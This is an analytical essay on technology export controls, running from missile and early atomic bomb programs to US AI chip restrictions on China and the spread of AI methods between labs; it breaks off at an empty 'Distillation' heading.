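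South Korea's missiles followed the agreements fairly closely. In 2017, South Korea tested one with a range of 800 kilometers, five years after getting permission. With its shipyards, chip factories and car industry, the country could surely have built such a missile earlier if its government had been willing to quarrel with Washington. The bargain lasted about four decades and ended because North Korea's missiles had come to worry both allies more than South Korea's did.

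### Suppressed, or spreading?

In November 1995, American intelligence agencies predicted that no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would build or acquire a missile able to hit the contiguous United States within 15 years. They assumed that countries with such missiles would not sell them, because those countries belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) or had agreed to follow its guidelines. They also expected the regime to remain a substantial barrier.

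Two reviews criticized this reasoning in 1996. The GAO said the estimate had presented important assumptions as judgments based on facts. A panel led by former CIA director Robert Gates found no political interference but thought the estimate had put "too much of a burden" on a voluntary regime in which every country makes its own decisions. The panel still called the MTCR a positive influence.

The prediction was right. North Korea did not test a missile with the necessary range until 2017, nearly 22 years later. The reviewers could still be right about the reasoning, since poverty and technical failures may have held North Korea back as much as the MTCR did. North Korea was also outside the MTCR, so the intelligence analysts had been relying on its possible suppliers to show restraint.

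Later assessments of the regime seem to conflict. Spector wrote in 2018 that the regime and the norm it created had suppressed missile proliferation "to a remarkable degree". Brockmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that missiles of various ranges and the technology behind them had spread to more states and to armed groups. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, noted that the number of states with cruise missiles rose from three in 1987 to 23 in 2021. They concluded that a state willing to pay for advanced missiles "likely will succeed", though the regime can delay it and raise its costs.

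Much of the disagreement comes from what each analysis counts. Spector counts ten states that have both weapons of mass destruction and missiles above the MTCR threshold, including the five long-established nuclear powers. Most new owners of cruise missiles have no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so they add to Alberque and Wright's total but not to Spector's. Spector's measure is closer to the regime's original purpose, but it makes the regime look more effective than it is, because a country that gives up its nuclear program counts as a success even if it keeps its missiles. Several countries gave up nuclear programs in the 1990s for reasons that had little to do with missile controls.

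Better evidence comes from comparing early and late starters. Bowen cites the analyst Aaron Karp, who found that by the mid-1990s only Brazil, Israel and India had moved beyond technology derived from old Soviet missiles. All three had started before the MTCR and had some years of access to Western technology. Iran, Iraq and North Korea had not got past that stage. This pattern is consistent with the regime working, but Israel, India and Brazil also had stronger industry and more engineers. Iran and North Korea have since gone well beyond the Scud, so the regime at best delayed them.

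Brazil's experience shows how easy it is to overstate the regime's effect. Bowen wrote that the embargo had brought Brazil's VLS space rocket to a virtual standstill. Brazil gave up its military missile programs and joined the MTCR in 1995, which made it eligible to import the technology it lacked. The embargo was formally over, although eligibility did not guarantee any sales. The VLS failed on its first two flights, in 1997 and 1999, and a third rocket exploded on the ground in 2003, killing 21 people. Brazil later canceled the program without the rocket having reached orbit. The embargo had probably slowed the VLS, but it was evidently not the only obstacle.

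### What the United States now wants from the regime

American policy has been moving away from general denial, starting with drones. From 2017 the United States asked other members to relax the rules for large drones, arguing that China and others were taking the market. It failed to win consensus, mainly because Russia objected. In July 2020 the Trump administration began on its own to treat certain large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* notes that American weapons manufacturers had lobbied for the change for years. The Biden administration kept it.

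In January 2025, President Biden went further with a memorandum that allowed case-by-case review of some exports of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls. According to Mondaq's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance for the Implementation of the Missile Technology*, it still excluded complete production facilities that would let a recipient make such systems independently. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* adds that the United States would generally continue to oppose exports of Category I military missiles to countries outside the regime, and would try to keep advanced technology and expertise from unauthorized users.

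The second Trump administration changed the treatment of drones again on September 15, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that the State Department now reviews drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* names the United Arab Emirates and Eastern European countries as likely customers.

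In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to export some civilian drones to allies and partners (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports*, 2026). In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) called for more cooperation with allies and better protection of American technology from theft. Payload, a space-industry news outlet, reports that the strategy mentions reform of the MTCR as a way to get larger contributions from allies.

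In 1987 officials exempted manned aircraft from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) because too many countries already traded in them. The same reasoning now applies to drones. Refusing to sell a drone delays the buyer only if nobody else will supply one, and press reports and outside experts name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of drones above the MTCR threshold.

Some analysts want to go further and use exports to strengthen allies. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues for treating the supply of more capable American missiles and drones to chosen countries as "part of the solution, not as the problem". Lowenstein Sandler's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies and Prevent New Nuclear* contends that allies with good conventional missiles will have less reason to build nuclear weapons. South Korea is a discouraging example so far, because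 public support there for a national nuclear arsenal has stayed high since the missile limits ended.

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could later justify looser rules for conventionally armed missiles. The 2025 memorandum did loosen the missile rules somewhat. As the United States now applies it, the MTCR is becoming less of a general effort to keep a dangerous technology scarce and more like CoCom, which withheld technology from a particular group of rivals. The United States will now consider selling missiles to trusted partners, but it still refuses to sell them complete factories for making missiles, and that ban has changed less than the other rules.

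## Can knowledge move without the people who hold it? The early atomic bomb programs

Missile suppliers usually withheld equipment and know-how together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The early atomic bomb programs come closer to testing know-how alone. After the Second World War, the United States tried to keep its knowledge of the bomb from Britain, an ally, and the Soviet Union, a rival. Britain had scientists who had helped build the bomb but had left their papers in America, while the Soviet Union had stolen papers but none of the people who had built it. Both countries set out to copy the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union took four years and Britain more than five, although the Americans had built the original in about three.

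### Britain after the 1946 Act

British scientists, including refugees from fascism, led the way in arguing that a bomb was feasible, and more than twenty of them later worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it. Congress then ended the partnership. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put the American program under civilian control originally offered some exchange of scientific information, Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In April 1946 a Senate committee added what Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) calls a "draconian secrecy provision". When President Truman signed the bill that August as the Atomic Energy Act, passing on "restricted data", which included civilian information, could carry the death penalty.

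Under an agreement with the Americans, the British had left their written records at Los Alamos, so they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to copy the bomb without repeating the laboratory's work. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, was especially helpful because he had been spying for the Soviet Union and so remembered more than his colleagues. He had also taken some papers.

Much of this history comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 article on tacit knowledge, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The British team could list the bomb's components and explain its principles, but knew much less about how to make it. No member had worked on every part. The team had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were in American files, and it knew little about working with plutonium metal. It also changed the design because it thought a bomber shouldn't take off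 with a fully assembled weapon, for safety reasons.

In November 1944, planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone.

Britain tested its bomb on October 3, 1952, and Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates the plans for it to January 1947. The Act must have delayed the British somewhat, since they had to reproduce existing results. But they also had less money than the Americans, and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. In the final year the team was still solving design problems and was short of plutonium, so American weapon data alone might not have brought the test forward by much. In 1958, a year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, the United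 States resumed sharing weapons information with it.

### What the spies saved the Soviet Union

By October 1941 a spy in London had sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was possible. The historian David Holloway says that Soviet officials did nothing with it at first (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In June 1945 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. After Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb the country's first priority, and its designers decided that copying the American one would be quickest.

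In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. It tested one in August 1949, which implies that spying saved two or three years. A Carnegie Corporation of New York account of his book (1995) gave a looser estimate of "months or even years". In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin doubted that spying had saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously, but he thought the material had spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

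The participants also disagreed about how much espionage had helped. Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, wrote that it had provided "very important guidelines for our research". Yuli Khariton, who led the weapon design, later said that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. Khariton may have been defending his colleagues' reputations. Kurchatov had hidden the source of his information from most of them, and they had credited him with remarkable scientific intuition. Many learned only around the end of the Soviet era how much of his information had come from spies.

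The time a stolen design saves depends on when the rest of the program will be ready. Suppose a country cannot make enough plutonium for a bomb until 1949. A stolen design saves it two years if its own designers would have finished in 1951, but no time if they would have finished in 1948.

The Soviet program spent a long time waiting for materials. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get their uranium. That December, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany that was about to join the Soviet zone. Soviet searchers found another 100 tons, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. If he was right, the American removal of the 1,000 tons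 probably delayed that reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in East Germany, and the shortage eased.

By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet program, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, but trouble with plutonium production helped delay it. American analysts had expected the Soviets to take longer. According to the CIA, an October 1946 estimate put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

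All this supports the view that uranium and industrial capacity set the pace, but the stolen information also affected what the factories tried to make. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that knowing a plutonium bomb had worked let the Soviets concentrate on plutonium at first, without an equally urgent effort to enrich uranium. They had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so if they had doubted the plutonium design and relied on uranium instead, they could not have tested a bomb before then. This fits Holloway's estimate, so two years seems a reasonable guess for the time the spies saved, though Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb without them.

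### What bomb designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi use the Soviet and British programs to argue that bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge. The Soviets had a description of the bomb and the British had people who had worked on it, yet both had to learn much of the work again.

The first American designers had also expected an easier job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be simple once there was enough plutonium. The first staffing plan was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

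The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers said their computer models were only approximations. They relied on judgment acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to become a good designer, and that the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers even at the height of the Cold War.

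Factories needed this judgment too, because written specifications never covered everything. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California answered 150 to 200 queries a month for each weapon system, many about whether a slight nick or scratch on a part mattered.

Livermore's early history is some of the best evidence for the argument. It opened in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory, and its cleared staff could read the diagrams and data from Los Alamos. Its first two tests still failed badly, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. Its first successful test came in March 1955. However, Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its inexperienced designers were also trying something new.

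MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". If nobody designed or built them for two generations, the people with the necessary skills would be gone, and their successors would have to reinvent much of the work from the surviving documents. A voluntary pause in American testing from 1958 gave a hint of this. Some experienced designers left, and younger ones came to trust their computer programs too much. Later tests showed that they had badly underestimated how aging affected the weapons.

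The obvious objection is that later programs succeeded without help from the people who had done it before.

| Program | Start | First test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |

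The first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the essential skills can pass only from person to person. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that each country reinvented the skills for itself and took longer than the original American project.

Their reply explains how the other countries succeeded, but the dates are weak evidence for it. The Americans had far more money and industry than anyone else. The other countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody knows how long design alone would have taken them. Britain, the only country in the table whose staff had helped design an earlier bomb, was slower than the Soviet Union. Experienced people probably helped the British, but less than Stalin's unlimited budget helped the Soviets.

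The two sociologists also conceded that later programs knew a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known, and that engineers could learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power. They acknowledged too that some designers had a motive to stress their own judgment, because they opposed a ban on testing. Dennis concludes, more modestly, that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a program but doesn't stop it.

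Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now a laboratory can buy a machine. A seller of such machines therefore supplies some know-how with them. Before 1991, however, Iraq bought much of the equipment its bomb program needed and was still short of skilled people.

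### Engineers who crossed over

In the 1930s, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read the inventor's papers. But according to Dennis, only people who had already built one at the inventor's Berkeley laboratory managed to build another elsewhere. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in America, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

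Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, carried centrifuge technology in the same way. He had spent years in the Soviet Union working with German specialists on machines for enriching uranium. The Soviets released him in 1956 without letting him take any notes. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* reports that he was astonished at a meeting in Amsterdam the next year to learn how far behind the West was. "I had it in my head," he recalled. He rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia under American government supervision.

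The University of Virginia was a good place for Zippe's work because physicists there already understood the principle of the centrifuge. Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Jesse Beams* describes how Beams, a physicist at the university, had used one to separate uranium during the war. Officials chose another method because they doubted that centrifuges would produce enough in time. Zippe added practical experience, and his work there resembled the active teaching that Bucy's task force ranked highest.

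The Soviets had kept Zippe's papers but lost control of what he knew. The United States then made a different mistake by publishing the Virginia reports that later centrifuge programs used. Zippe had to bring the know-how to Virginia in person, but others could then learn it from the reports, at least for a fairly simple machine.

Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American electrical engineers who had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's Soviet spy ring, fled to Czechoslovakia. In 1956 they moved to Leningrad under the names Joseph Berg and Philip Staros and took charge of an electronics laboratory. In *Whale Jump* (2014), Lashevsky, Havkin and Lavrentyev, who had always known the pair by their false names, describe computer memory units that the Americans' team created.

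In 1962, the two men proposed turning the new city of Zelenograd into a center for microelectronics, according to Asia Times (2022). IEEE Computer Society's *Joel Barr, aka Iosif Veniaminovich Berg* reports that Russian colleagues credited them as the fathers of the Soviet industry. Yet Soviet chipmaking still lagged and depended on Western machines.

This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that moving people transfers know-how. Physics Today (1985) called Barr and Sarant competent but not particularly outstanding engineers. They had also left the United States before anyone there had made an integrated circuit, so they could not have brought experience of producing one. Like other Soviet engineers, they followed American chip development from a distance. They did bring a general knowledge of American electronics and enough confidence to argue for a new industry.

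### Have weapons become too complex to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that a country behind in weapons technology could once catch up cheaply by copying the leader, but no longer can. Many scholars of international relations assume that catching up this way is still possible. HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete, entered service in 1906, and the first German equivalent followed in 1909. China has struggled much longer to match American jet fighters. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, about eleven years after the American F-22.

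In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) attribute the difficulty of copying modern weapons to their growing complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a rival with stolen files must still learn to make the parts and get them to work together. Gilli and Gilli write that this takes long and expensive trial and error, and that "shortcuts will go only so far".

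But the two cases differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial power that already built battleships. China was still fairly poor when work on the J-20 began in the 1990s, so some of its delay may reflect a limited ability to absorb outside knowledge, which has since improved.

A copy also doesn't have to be as good as the original to be useful. An article in China-US Focus argues that imitation lets China spend less than the United States and produce weapons faster and in larger numbers, though it warns that a country can fail to use this opportunity. By most outside estimates, China has built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. But the early J-20s flew with Russian engines because China had trouble making good enough ones.

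## What chip controls have done to China's AI developers

China's AI developers depend on foreign chips much as China's early J-20 fighters depended on foreign engines. The developers build models that compete with the best American ones, but most would rather train them on Nvidia's chips than on Chinese ones. Since October 2022, the United States has limited which Nvidia chips they can buy.

### Four years of rules and reversals

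| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses to send China advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, and for Americans to help its advanced chip plants |
| October 2023 | Restricted the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit the first limits |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights |
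| April 2025 | Restricted the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Began considering sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad |

The H20 restriction immediately stopped Nvidia's sales of the chip in China. Nvidia sold none there in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. By the time the US government reversed the restriction, the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips.

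Much the same happened with the H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first chips arrived in August, under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

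AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the US-approved chips by November, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason.

Chinese companies could also rent time on Nvidia chips in data centers abroad instead of importing them. The rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) said it brings the limits on remote access into line with those on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters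 in China. The threshold is low, roughly the computing power of 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. While tightening these hardware controls, it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control category for model weights, which anyone can copy.

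Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 a Senate committee chairman gave the last approval leaders wanted before adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, which Congress has not yet passed, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months.

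### How much computing power China has

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use, and used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent (range 3 to 12 percent) of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

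A country could have many medium-sized sites and no giant one, so this comparison is weak evidence of China's total. A better sign that China is short of chips is that it has plenty of buildings and electricity but far less AI compute than the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. That is over two-fifths of the American figure, though it includes data centers that do no AI work. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had only about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a small fraction of the American share.

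Smuggling makes any estimate of China's compute uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how Chinese companies get and use compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. House Democrats are asking for records of an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

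Huawei is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will be about 4 percent of Nvidia's, the same figure as in the analysis that Anthropic cited. The full Epoch AI report behind that summary attributes the gap to both the number and the quality of Huawei's chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, and its newest, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

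The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of this stockpile in 2026.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
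| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

So about a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. The stockpile delayed the effect of the memory controls by about two years. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers gave it that year, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

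Beijing is now causing some of the shortage. The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Beijing evidently values a protected market for Huawei more than those chips. Chinese demand exceeds Huawei's supply by so much that the company has shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

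CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This suggests that the controls delay China's supply by roughly two or three years, assuming Beijing would let the chips in. The article also says that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase over 2026 would take Huawei well past Nvidia's current production.

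### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

China's AI developers have fallen less far behind than their shortage of chips would suggest. In May 2025 RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones by the end of that year. They were still some months behind in late 2026, but their developers had much less compute. The gap was this small partly because those developers used American chips in other countries.

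Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At twelve-month intervals, the next model would be six months behind the current schedule and the one after that a year behind. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cutoff, but data centers can still apply for licenses or serve Chinese customers below the threshold.

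Its competitor Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date. One source told The Business Times that the new rule could push the release into 2027. The same source attributed part of the delay so far to American labs' defenses against distillation, which are separate from chip controls.

On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If so, better methods made up for some of the compute Z.AI lacked, though the company has an obvious interest in making that claim.

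In January 2026, several Chinese technology executives played down the chance of catching up with the United States soon and pointed to the gap in computing power, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

### What Huawei's chips can do already

The best evidence that China is adapting comes from DeepSeek, which says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips now handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports figures from a two-hour period in which the average request contained about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The system typically began to answer in about a quarter of a second and then produced around 138 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a commercial service. Caching helped a great deal by letting the system reuse earlier work for most of the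 text it received.

DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips. Its figures are for running a finished model, which is easier to spread over weaker chips than training a new one. To run a model, a computer first processes the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer, which depends more on fast memory. Epoch AI explains that Huawei makes one version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory for the first step and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for another version suited to the second.

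Training on Chinese chips has gone less well. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's. The delivery company Meituan, however, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. The number of chips is believable, since Horinger alone has more than twice as many, but it is less clear that Meituan could keep them all working together long enough to train the model.

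If Meituan did what it says, China can train large models without Nvidia chips, and the controls now limit how many models it can train and how widely it can use them. Huawei's output does not support a claim by one of its executives, reported by Geopolitechs, that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions.

### Replacing the engineers and replacing the machines

The October 2022 rules covered people as well as machines. Within days, American toolmakers such as Lam Research and KLA began withdrawing staff from advanced Chinese plants, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The US government has since pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep other toolmakers' engineers away. Chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and spare parts, so losing these engineers should gradually reduce a factory's output.

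The Americans' departure has not stopped production. Less than a year later, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was making the Huawei phone processor that surprised US officials in 2023. This was a weak test of a servicing ban, because ASML's non-American employees could still maintain many of its machines, and nobody outside SMIC knows how many usable chips it would have made with full support.

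China has also hired people with chipmaking experience. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, became joint head of SMIC in 2017. By his own account, he and more than 2,000 engineers advanced SMIC's technology by five generations in about three years. They used foreign machines, most of which SMIC could still buy at the time.

China has found it much harder to replace the machines. TSMC uses EUV lithography machines, which ASML cannot sell to China, to print about twice as many transistors per square millimeter as SMIC can. SMIC partly compensates by using older machines to print the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and expects TSMC to keep its advantage until then.

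Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card with a false name. The prototype could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One of the main obstacles was the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss.

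Recruiting therefore seems to have given China much of the know-how it needed to run a modern factory, and some of what it needs to build an EUV machine. It has helped less with the parts that ASML buys from specialist suppliers such as Zeiss, because ASML's former engineers never made them. Any export list would class those parts as hardware, but China mainly lacks Zeiss's skill in making them.

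The other shortages look easier to fix. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. Software may improve faster, since Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to fix Huawei's programs. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its model on Huawei's chips. Other Chinese companies can copy that code immediately, but they still have to wait for Huawei to make the chips.

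## How fast AI methods reach rivals

Most AI methods spread more slowly than DeepSeek's published code. Rivals get them through papers, open models, new hires, theft, distillation and independent discovery. In several well-known cases a rival had a working equivalent within four months to a year.

### Papers, open models and people

In June 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI, a much smaller company, used that design for its first GPT model, released a year later, and then for ChatGPT.

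The leading labs now publish far less about their best models, but the AI Futures Project notes that competitors can still learn from model cards, the documents companies release with their models.

A company that releases an open model gives away the weights, so others can train the model further. Alibaba released its open Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of them trained on the outputs of R1, its own new open model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies then followed DeepSeek in releasing open models, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed ones. American labs can study all these models as easily as Chinese labs can. Companies can also change their minds about openness, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

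People carry know-how that isn't in any paper or set of weights. In April 2023, two researchers from Meta and one from Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral AI. The two from Meta had worked on LLaMA, the model Meta released that February. Mistral released its first model in September and said it beat a Meta model almost twice its size. According to the AI Futures Project, companies routinely question new hires about their former employers' technical secrets.

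American labs probably gain more know-how through hiring than they lose. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and it thinks most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. But a single senior researcher who returns to China could still take a great deal of know-how with them.

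Theft is harder to measure because undetected thefts leave no record. The best-known prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom the US government charged in March 2024. He began copying confidential files in May 2022, and Google didn't notice until December 2023. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, so what he stole was know-how about using hardware. Ding was starting his own company in China, but the case does not show how much time the files would have saved it.

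### Working it out again

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November and released R1 in January 2025, with a paper explaining how R1 was trained. Epoch AI's figures suggest that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

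The four months between o1 and R1 understate how long OpenAI had the method to itself, since it must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. But Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a strong lab needed little more than the news that reasoning models worked. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because once one runner had broken four minutes, others soon did too. Later builders of the atomic bomb also had the advantage of knowing that one could be built.

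AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better test of how far an outsider can get. A small academic team that knew the general architecture but not the details came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team published its system, RoseTTAFold, on July 15, 2021, the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. On one measure from a prediction contest, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent and AlphaFold 2 about 90. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute, so the missing details may not account for the whole difference.

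### Distillation

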